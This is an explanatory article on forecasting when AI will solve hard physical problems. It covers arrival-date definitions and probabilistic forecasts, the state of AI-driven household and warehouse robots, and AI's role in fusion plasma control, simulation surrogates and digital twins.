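# When AI Will Solve Hard Physical and Engineering Problems: Forecasts, Their Limits, and Planning Without a Date

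## What does it mean for AI to solve a hard physical problem?

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many kinds of task. By late 2026 the best such systems had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Many people expect AI to eventually solve hard physical problems too, such as developing practical fusion power, robots that can do most manual work, and new materials, but nobody knows when. In December 2026 progress on physical problems was still far behind progress in mathematics. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no fusion experiment had yet produced more electricity than it used.

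The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which bear on how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separately written checkers checked the raw proof. Mathematicians may need months to identify the new ideas, according to Understanding AI's *An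 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but by that weekend they knew the hypothesis was true. It joined hundreds of long-standing problems that AI had solved since September, by the count in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, has progressed at a different pace. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, wrote that only one machine had got more energy out of fusion than went into the fuel. That machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, fires 192 lasers at a tiny fuel target. Its best shot, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) dates to April 7, 2025, released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a "target gain" of 4.13. But the lasers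 use far more electricity than they deliver as light. Estimates for a shot of this size are about 300 megajoules (AIP, the American Institute of Physics), 400 (Physics World's *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*) and 422 (TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026)). So the record shot released only 2 or 3% as much energy as the lasers used in electricity, and a power plant would still have to convert that heat and radiation into current.

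For a laser fusion plant to produce useful power, laser efficiency times target gain times the share of heat converted to electricity must be well above 1. NIF's lasers are about 0.5% efficient. Riccardo Betti of the University of Rochester, cited in Physics World, says modern lasers could reach 20%, but that a plant would still need a gain of 50 to 100 or more. With 20% efficient lasers, a gain of 50 and 40% of its heat converted to electricity, a plant would generate four units of electricity for each unit its lasers use. It would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day, and its targets would have to cost tens of cents rather than hundreds of thousands of dollars. Better physics may raise the gain, but the firing rate and target price depend on machinery and manufacturing.

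A *physical problem* is one whose solution somebody must build, test or carry out in the material world. A rough test is whether a sceptic could check the answer without leaving a computer. That is possible for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not for a working fusion plant. Nearly every physical problem includes intellectual problems, and a single subject can contain both kinds. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study moving fluids, have a fatal flaw (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*), but anybody who wants a better pump must still build one and run water through it.

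It is uncertain how well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress on physical problems. *AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, forecast that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research would have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Digital progress has since been much faster than the study expected. It had listed proving a substantial new theorem among the tasks where AI was barely improving. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The proof is therefore weak evidence for either an earlier or a later date for fusion power.

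### Four rungs for a household robot

"When will AI solve it?" sounds like a question with one answer. Take a robot that clears up the kitchen after dinner. It has at least four rungs to climb:

1. It works once. It clears one kitchen, perhaps the one where its engineers trained it, perhaps on the tenth try.
2. It works reliably in homes it has never been in, with nobody standing by.
3. Households can buy it at a price that makes it worth having.
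4. It is common enough to change how people live, or how many cleaners and carers a country needs.

People usually call these stages *demonstration* (it works once), *deployment* (people use it for real work, which requires reliability and a reasonable price) and *scale* (people use it widely enough to matter).

Some invented numbers show how far apart the rungs can be. If a robot handles 40 objects when it clears up each evening, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, the chance of an evening without a mistake is 0.99 to the power 40, or about 67%. Something therefore goes wrong about one evening in three. At 99.9% per object, the household has a mishap about every 25 days. To have only one a year, the robot can make only one mistake in about 15,000 objects. On a good evening, a video of the robot that fails every third evening looks just like a video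 of the one that fails once a year, so a buyer can learn little about reliability from a demonstration.

A $30,000 household robot that lasts five years and does two hours of useful work a day costs about $8 an hour before repairs. If it does only half an hour of work a day, it costs about $33 an hour, and many people could hire a cleaner for that. Robots would also take time to become common. In a country of 100 million households, putting one in every tenth home would take ten million robots, and a factory that makes 200,000 a year would need fifty years to build them.

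We therefore need a stricter term, *arrival date*, meaning the date on which a stated capability first exists at a stated level of reliability and cost. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for similar precision. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop, though a nuclear weapon is surely harder to develop than an axe. It proposes choosing one technology and defining it concretely before making assumptions about the AI and estimating how long the work would take.

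Fusion forecasts are hard to compare without such definitions. The company Helion Energy plans to supply electricity to Microsoft from 2028. TechSpot reports that Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, and puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. These dates differ partly because a first sale to one customer and a mature commercial reactor are different events. But there is also a real disagreement about timing, since Helion would have to reach Cowley's pilot stage about ten years before the date he is confident of. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international fusion project ITER, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds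 at most, too short for any grid operator to buy. A forecast of "fusion power" would have to specify a duration to settle whether such bursts count.

Public bodies face the same spread of dates. The European Commission's fusion plan of December 2026 aims to have two pilot facilities running in the early 2030s, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește terenul pentru accelerarea dezvoltării energiei prin fuziune*. The Spanish physicist José Manuel Perlado thinks 2034 to 2036 is more likely, with another four or five years before fusion plants feed the grid. The newspaper report that gives his estimate, ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026), puts the first commercial plants between the end of this decade and the middle of the next, and large-scale use between 2040 and 2050.

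### Designing, controlling and doing the work

The word "solve" is also ambiguous about what the AI does. The AI need not do all the work. Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof together, and a planner who needs cheap electricity has no reason to care who gets the credit. But AI can help with a physical problem in three quite different ways, and each needs different equipment.

One part of the work is design and analysis, which takes only computers. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers gave a language-model tool called MADA a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule and a request in ordinary language. MADA wrote the complete input for a physics simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new target design. Somebody must still manufacture such a target and wait for a turn on the laser at the National Ignition Facility. The laboratory has meanwhile lowered the laser's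 maximum shot energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules as a precaution while workers refurbish the one-ton modules that hold the final optics, which is physical work that a design tool can't do.

Solving a hard physical problem can also mean controlling a machine while it runs. A fusion plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms, and operators must predict and steer it from moment to moment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted by ABC Color, calls these plasmas extraordinarily complex and notes that scientists already use AI on them. For a kitchen robot, control means turning camera images into hand movements. The AI needs sensors, a machine to steer, and speed, because even the right movement can fail to save a plate if it comes two seconds late.

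AI can also do the physical work itself, through robots that weld, pour concrete, assemble parts or handle laboratory samples. That takes many robots, which somebody has to build first. A household robot combines control and physical labour in one machine, and that machine is the whole product. In fusion the two can be separate, since software could control a plasma very well in a plant that human crews took twelve years to build. So a claim that AI will "solve fusion" by some date may mean that AI will have finished a sound design by then, or that plants will be standing, which could be decades later.

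### How to read a forecast

Since nobody can name an arrival date with confidence, forecasters give probabilities. Suppose that one of them considers the kitchen robot on the third rung: on sale for under $20,000, and able to clear an unfamiliar kitchen without help or breakage on 99 evenings out of 100. The forecaster puts the chance that such a robot exists by the end of 2029 at 10%, by the end of 2034 at 50%, and by the end of 2055 at 90%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

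The *median forecast* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the robot is as likely as not to have arrived, here the end of 2034. A plan that fails unless the robot arrives by then has, by the forecaster's estimate, an even chance of failing.

The *80% interval* runs from the date with a 10% chance that the technology arrives earlier to the date with a 10% chance that it has not arrived by then. Here that is from the end of 2029 to the end of 2055, or from five years before the median to twenty-one years after it. Lopsided intervals are natural for technologies, because the remaining steps take some minimum time but can drag on without limit. A robot that arrives in 2041 does not prove the forecaster wrong. One can only judge intervals over many forecasts, where about eight in ten arrivals should fall inside. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance that the technology never arrives cannot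 give an upper end.

A *conditional forecast* holds only if something else happens first. Say the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that by 2030 AI can do any job that a person can do remotely from a desk. If that happens, the chance of the kitchen robot by 2034 is 74%. If it does not, the chance is 34%. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.40 × 0.74 + 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.296 + 0.204 = 0.50

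The forecaster and the beliefs are the same, but anyone who repeats the 74% without the "if" makes a roughly even chance look like a good bet. Much writing about advanced AI is conditional in this way. The method in Epoch AI's essay is to start from an assumption, such as that an AI can replace a remote worker while running on a single high-end chip, and then estimate how long a given number of such workers would need. The estimate is only as good as the assumption, but readers can see the assumption and change it.

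### Who needs the date

These distinctions matter most to people who must pay now for things that will last for decades. If large-scale fusion arrives in the 2040s, as ABC Color reports, a utility that replaces an old power station today will still be running the new one. AI could help cut emissions from energy, industry and transport, but Epoch AI finds that this depends heavily on what societies choose to deploy. A country that counts on such cuts too early will have emitted the carbon by the time it learns of the mistake. In the same study, Epoch AI expects that the drugs regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, so a health service planning for the next few years can expect little from medicines that AI has yet to invent. The architects of a hospital or port must fix door widths and floor layouts now, for a building that may stand for fifty years, without knowing whether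 people or robots will do the lifting in it.

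## How well can AI-driven robots do physical work today?

In late 2026, robots did simple handling jobs reliably in places set up for them. They could do many harder jobs under good conditions, but few of those reliably in an ordinary home. The AI that controls robots was improving much faster than a year earlier, and roboticists disagreed about how many of the remaining problems better AI would solve.

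The broadest assessment is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 report for Epoch AI. It covers 14 concrete tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, Rivière and Denain took the best robot of any shape and assessed its success rate, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and whether it could handle objects and places it had not met in training. They then gave the task one of five ratings. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat a fixed script or follow a remote operator.

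| Rating | What it means | Tasks with this rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
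| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in the real world, within a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking warehouse items; working underwater |

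Warehouse picking has the best record of the handling tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that handles 2,000 items in a shift would fail 20 times at 99% and twice at 99.9%. Either rate is workable in a warehouse, because Vulcan calls a person when it cannot handle an item.

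The best evidence on package sorting came from an uncut, hour-long video by Figure, a company that makes humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape). Most robotics videos are short, edited clips, which are weaker evidence. Figure's robot turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes, and handled soft packages more gently than cardboard ones. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

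Robots' success at folding laundry has depended on the item. Physical Intelligence, a startup that trains general models for robots, reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. But towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

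Small objects gave robots more trouble. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key at about a fifth of human speed. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests its makers had trained it on that lock. Unlocking the door was one of a series of household tasks on which the company's success rate averaged about 52%.

In furniture assembly, the best robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. In cooking, robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but people had peeled and cut the ingredients for the grill beforehand. Apart from specialized machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad.

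### Why new places are a bigger obstacle than speed

*Transfer* is the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Rivière and Denain regard the lack of it as the main obstacle to useful robots. A robot can work without transfer in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the shelves and lighting to suit the machine, but not in a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture.

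Benjie Holson, a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, set 15 household challenges for robots and expected them to take up to a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. But Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions in February. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen, and another learned to tidy from data from about 104 homes. Nobody had tested harder variations, such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

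Speed mattered less, because although robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person, a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes three times as long does 6.7 hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one that takes ten times as long does only two hours' worth. Even that may suit a household where the robot works while everyone is out. Cooking is harder to do slowly, because a late step can spoil the meal.

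Navigation scored well for a related reason, which is that small errors rarely matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

### How a robot learns to move

Language models could plan household jobs before they could carry them out. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with finding a rag, but other software had to move the arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In 2023 Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given an instruction and a camera image, the new model produced numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation.

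Engineers call this a *vision-language-action model*. It is one kind of *robot foundation model*, which first learns from a very broad collection of data and then trains on particular jobs. For the second stage, a person usually steers the robot through the job by remote control hundreds of times, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. The model has already learned what a teapot is in the first stage, before anyone shows it how to fill one. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model of this kind with models it had trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

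Training data for robots is scarce. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) contrasts the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that train a language model with the million or so episodes in the largest robot datasets. An episode records everything the robot saw and did during one task, so it contains far more than a token. But somebody usually has to operate a robot to create an episode, whereas the text for language models had already been written. If an episode lasts a minute, one operator would need about eight working years to record a million of them. Holson says each step towards wider generalization seems to need ten times more data. After three such steps, recording the data would take about 8,000 working years.

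Simulation is much cheaper, since a computer can run thousands of versions of a movement in seconds. But what a robot learns there may not carry over to the real world. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. Like a blindfolded gymnast, a robot can superbly perform a routine it practised in simulation, but it fails when an unexpected kerb or small child is in the way. According to The Economist's survey of the field, carried by Hindustan Times, this is why robots' sporting feats reveal little about their usefulness.

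Engineers can add random kerbs to the simulation. They can also train robots in a *world model*, an AI system that generates an interactive video of a realistic scene, as some developers of self-driving cars already do. But world models do poorly on situations outside their training data, so developers still have to collect data from the real world. Asimov, a startup in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they work. AgiBot, in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", including a mock convenience store, where people operate robots remotely. One robotics executive estimates that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gathers video, but it is hard to get customers to take that many robots before they work well.

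### What changed in the autumn of 2026

In summer 2026, general-purpose language models were still poor at moving robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time. Models did far better when they supervised a specialized model that produced the movements.

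OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and promoted it mainly as a model for operating computers. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm, which it had not been designed to control, and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra adjusted its strokes after seeing each result, and Williams calls its fifth attempt "astonishingly good".

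Larger tests confirmed the skill, at least in simulation. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated handling tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% success for Astra, against 36.8% and 28.0% for two leading specialized models. Nvidia's researchers reached 74.8% by running Astra in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That cost about $36 per completed task, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). A simpler set-up succeeded 66.3% of the time for about $2 per completed task, but Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds per response, while specialized models respond in milliseconds.

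Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which it briefly had the highest score. Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialized models did better. If the set had included a couple more precise tasks, Astra might not have ranked first.

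In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models, some of them newer than GPT-6 Astra, on a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way. But in 90 attempts the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once,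 though the instructions described it as fragile.

Real machines show a similar split between easy and hard tasks. Astra, steering two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a harder task in only 2 of 20, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, which works out to about three minutes and $12 per attempt. For comparison, Rivière and Denain put an average visit from a professional cleaner in the United States at $175.

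Better control software can also make the same model cheaper to use. Researchers at RoboCurve, a non-profit, had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, first with its original controls and then with controls that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and all ten with the new ones, Laurente-Ticong reports, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost per attempt fell from $164 to about $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but such a large drop in cost is unlikely to be luck.

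### Which February ratings have changed?

None of the 14 ratings has clearly changed. The autumn tests used different tasks from the rated ones, mostly in simulation, and robots still had the shortcomings that had limited their ratings. In kitchen cleaning, for example, a Stanford and Caltech team used Astra to run a humanoid in an unfamiliar laboratory kitchen, with no training data from that room. The robot threw away spoiled milk and searched its stored images to find medicine, which it fetched from a drawer. That is impressive, but Rivière and Denain's task includes loading the dishwasher, putting clean items away and wiping the surfaces. A Figure robot could already load a dishwasher in February, but the general-purpose models in the November test almost never managed it in simulation.

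The case for a higher rating is strongest for inserting small objects. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the odds that the leading model would outscore a rival on such tasks rose 21-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra also fitted a part onto a cart correctly in all ten of its simulated conveyor trials. However, the February task requires a robot to handle unfamiliar keys or cards, and success with one simulated part is weak evidence that a robot can do that.

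The larger change is in what holds robots back. In February, the main obstacle was poor transfer, and slowness was a lesser problem. Astra can attempt a job in an unfamiliar kitchen without a single demonstration there, but it does so slowly and at great expense. Its delays also differ from the slowness that Rivière and Denain discounted. A robot can still fold towels at a fifth of human speed, but it cannot catch a falling glass if it stands idle for many seconds between movements. Berman and colleagues estimated that real-time control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4.

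### How near are general-purpose robots?

Optimists expect the remaining gap to close quickly because robots now improve along with general-purpose AI. Playground rates robot-control models the way chess players are rated, by how often one outscores another. The leader's odds of beating a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. These odds rank the models but are weak evidence of whether a robot is reliable enough to use. A more direct measure, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time, rose from 25% to 43% in three months on five long-running tests. Playground calculates that after another year at the recent pace, the best model would finish nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

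Some people in the industry go further. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thinks OpenAI's next major model, GPT-7, might solve robot intelligence outright in 2027, according to 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once robots can reliably perform short series of dexterous movements, AI can already chain them into complex jobs. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Both men stand to gain if others believe them. A stronger argument is that AI can speed up robotics research as well as control robots. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, which would ease the shortage of robot data even if Astra never runs a household robot.

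Falling hardware prices help too. The Economist's survey reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $83,000) to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). But in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs reports an estimate by Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots goes on the robot itself. Most of the rest pays for systems that protect people from heavy, fast-moving equipment. Lighter humanoids might need less of this protection, but few of them do ordinary work so far. Entertainment, research and data gathering accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times.

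OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team is ambiguous evidence of how well AI can control robots. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reported in November that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams because its general models could now run robots. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University takes this as a sign that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem, but the company was also trying to control its costs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), Shi still expects robots to need small models on board, since language models are slow and depend on a constant connection to distant servers. Russ Tedrake, who runs Walden Robotics, points out that robotics firms have machines working in factories, which gives them experience and data that the AI laboratories lack.

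Many roboticists expect slower progress because a useful robot must repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, often in dust or grease. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which is about four and a half years of work for a joint that bends ten times a minute, 20 hours a day. In the Stanford and Caltech kitchen, the motors in the robot's fingers overheated during long use. Agility Robotics traced unexplained shutdowns in some of its older robots to a chip that had gradually shifted out of place. Better AI may help engineers find such faults, but only after they appear.

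A humanoid on two legs falls over if it loses power, and the sudden, energetic movements it needs to keep its balance are dangerous to anyone nearby. Holson therefore prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. Making robots weaker would also make them safer, but would rule out much of the heavy work people want them to do.

The objection that robots lack a good sense of touch has weakened. Robot hands are still less sensitive than human hands, which can find a grain of sand by feel. Holson had assumed that a robot would need to sense force to turn a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by training its model on more video demonstrations. Finding keys in a pocket, where a camera can't see, is still a problem.

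Reliability is also slow to prove. The kitchen robot that handles 40 objects an evening and has one mishap a year makes one mistake in about 15,000 objects. To be 95% confident that it is that reliable, its maker would have to watch it handle about 45,000 objects without a mistake, which would take three years in one household or less than two weeks across 100. The result applies only to the version tested, so a maker that changes the AI model every few months has to repeat the test each time. A two-week test would also miss failures caused by wear, such as a wire that breaks in the third year.

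## What has AI contributed to fusion, materials and other engineering research?

AI can speed up engineering research long before robots are reliable, because much of that research is calculation. By late 2026 it had cut the time for some fusion simulations from weeks to seconds or less, proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals, and arranged components on commercial chips. It had helped much less with questions that require long physical tests, such as which metal will survive for years inside a fusion reactor.

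### How much energy a fusion plant must produce

Most fusion developers plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Such a plant has to produce far more energy than it uses. It also needs walls that withstand radiation, a way to make its own tritium, and machinery that runs for months without breaking down.

The best-studied design is the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber in which strong magnets hold the plasma. Physicists measure its performance by Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that reaches the plasma. The tokamak record is 0.67, according to Grout's *Fusion Energy*. The JET machine in Britain set it in 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 24 MW of heating.

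Like NIF's target gain, Q leaves out the electricity lost before the energy reaches the fuel, so a plant at Q = 1 is far from breaking even. Suppose a plant produces 2,000 MW of fusion power, as Europe's planned DEMO plant would. Its heaters turn half their electricity into plasma heat, its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity, and its pumps and cooling equipment use 200 MW.

| Q | Heating that reaches the plasma (MW) | Electricity the heaters use (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Left for the grid (MW) |
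|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | −2,600 |
| 5 | 400 | 800 | 960 | −40 |
| 10 | 200 | 400 | 880 | 280 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 | 820 | 520 |

Such a plant needs a Q slightly above 5 just to power itself. DEMO's designers are aiming for a Q of 40 and expect to supply about 500 MW to the grid.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is finishing a tokamak in Massachusetts, SPARC, which it expects to be the first to pass Q = 1. SPARC will not generate electricity, but CFS designed it to exceed Q = 10, which Shankland presents as a comfortable margin. The main reason for confidence is the magnets, which would contribute more to SPARC's success than AI. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 in the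 much larger ITER. Outside reviewers had doubted that CFS could build such magnets, but it has now tested 13 of the main ones and found them nearly identical.

### Controlling the plasma

A plasma that drifts or becomes unstable can suddenly cool and damage the machine, so control software must keep adjusting the magnets. Neural networks have done this in experiments since the 1990s. The modern work began with *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022), a collaboration between Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. The researchers trained an AI in a simulator, scoring it higher the closer it kept the plasma to a target shape, then connected it to a real tokamak, TCV, without further training. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, held the plasma in several shapes, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in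 the chamber at once. Engineers had previously designed a set of separate controllers for each new shape.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that forecast tearing instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead at DIII-D, a tokamak near San Diego, and changed the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid them. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a way that lets heat escape. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a control system for using AI more widely in that machine's experiments.

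These results come from real plasmas, so they are much stronger evidence than simulations would be. But the pulses lasted seconds, and neither machine was built to reach Q = 1. A good controller can improve a tokamak's performance only within the limits of its hardware, such as the strength of its magnets.

### Faster simulation, and a model that learns from each pulse

The most detailed plasma simulations can take weeks on large computers. Researchers therefore train a *surrogate model*, an AI model that learns from many finished simulations to predict the result of a new one. It is much faster because it does not work through the physics again, but it is only reliable for conditions like those it learned from. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says in *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* that surrogates can run millions of times faster than the original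 simulations, which would cut a week-long calculation to less than a second.

Speed matters because experimenters have little time between pulses. *Technical Aspects of Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)* (2025) reports that the gap is about ten minutes in most tokamaks, and that processing the data can take up most of it. According to the same paper, a surrogate must also be very stable, because a simulator that advances a millisecond at a time would take about 10,000 steps to cover one of SPARC's main pulses. If an error grew by only 0.01% at each step, it would be 2.7 times its original size by the end. Instruments also measure only part of the plasma's state, so the simulator starts with incomplete information.

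In October 2026 CFS announced a more ambitious project, a *digital twin* of SPARC, which is a computer model that engineers keep matching to the real machine. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) describes how it should work. Physicists choose the heating, magnetic field and other settings for a pulse, and the twin forecasts what the plasma will do. After the pulse, the software compares the forecast with SPARC's measurements, corrects itself and suggests settings for the next pulse. It will combine three established physics programs with surrogates, and will also learn from past experiments on other machines. The partners include four US national laboratories, Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

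The developers want to forecast a whole pulse in under 20 minutes. That would be too slow for most of today's tokamaks, but they expect it to be fast enough for SPARC. They have not achieved it yet, and SPARC is not running, so they will first test the methods on an existing tokamak. Researchers from Jefferson Lab and their partners have already applied a related technique to DIII-D, a working tokamak, according to Nuclear News' *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D* (2026). They built a digital twin of some of its magnet coils that adapts as the hardware changes from one pulse to the next.

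AI has also helped with the mathematics behind the simulations. In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured limits on the magnetic fields that can hold a plasma steady in three dimensions. In September 2026 Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, published exact solutions that contradicted the conjecture. Landreman and three colleagues then used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to look for less symmetrical solutions, and found promising candidates within hours, according to TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*. Programmers can use exact solutions to check whether their simulation software gives the right answer, but the solutions do not bring a power plant much closer by themselves.

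### Walls, fuel and running time

About 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion leaves the plasma as fast neutrons, which knock atoms in the walls out of place and make the metal radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor at UCLA, warned in a Financial Times article reported on by Antena 3 that this will limit what human maintenance crews can do. If certain parts inside the chamber fail, operators will have to shut down the whole reactor.

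AI can help protect a fusion machine's walls from heat. *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* (2026) presents a model that approximates simulations of the plasma's outer edge. Its developers used it to predict, for several machines, how much of another element operators must add so that the plasma cools before it touches the wall. But cooling the plasma does not stop neutrons, which carry no charge and pass straight through a magnetic field. No plant has exposed its parts to fusion conditions continuously, so there is little data for training AI to predict how they would age. Engineers are building a particle accelerator in Granada, IFMIF-DONES, to bombard material samples with neutrons similar to those from fusion.

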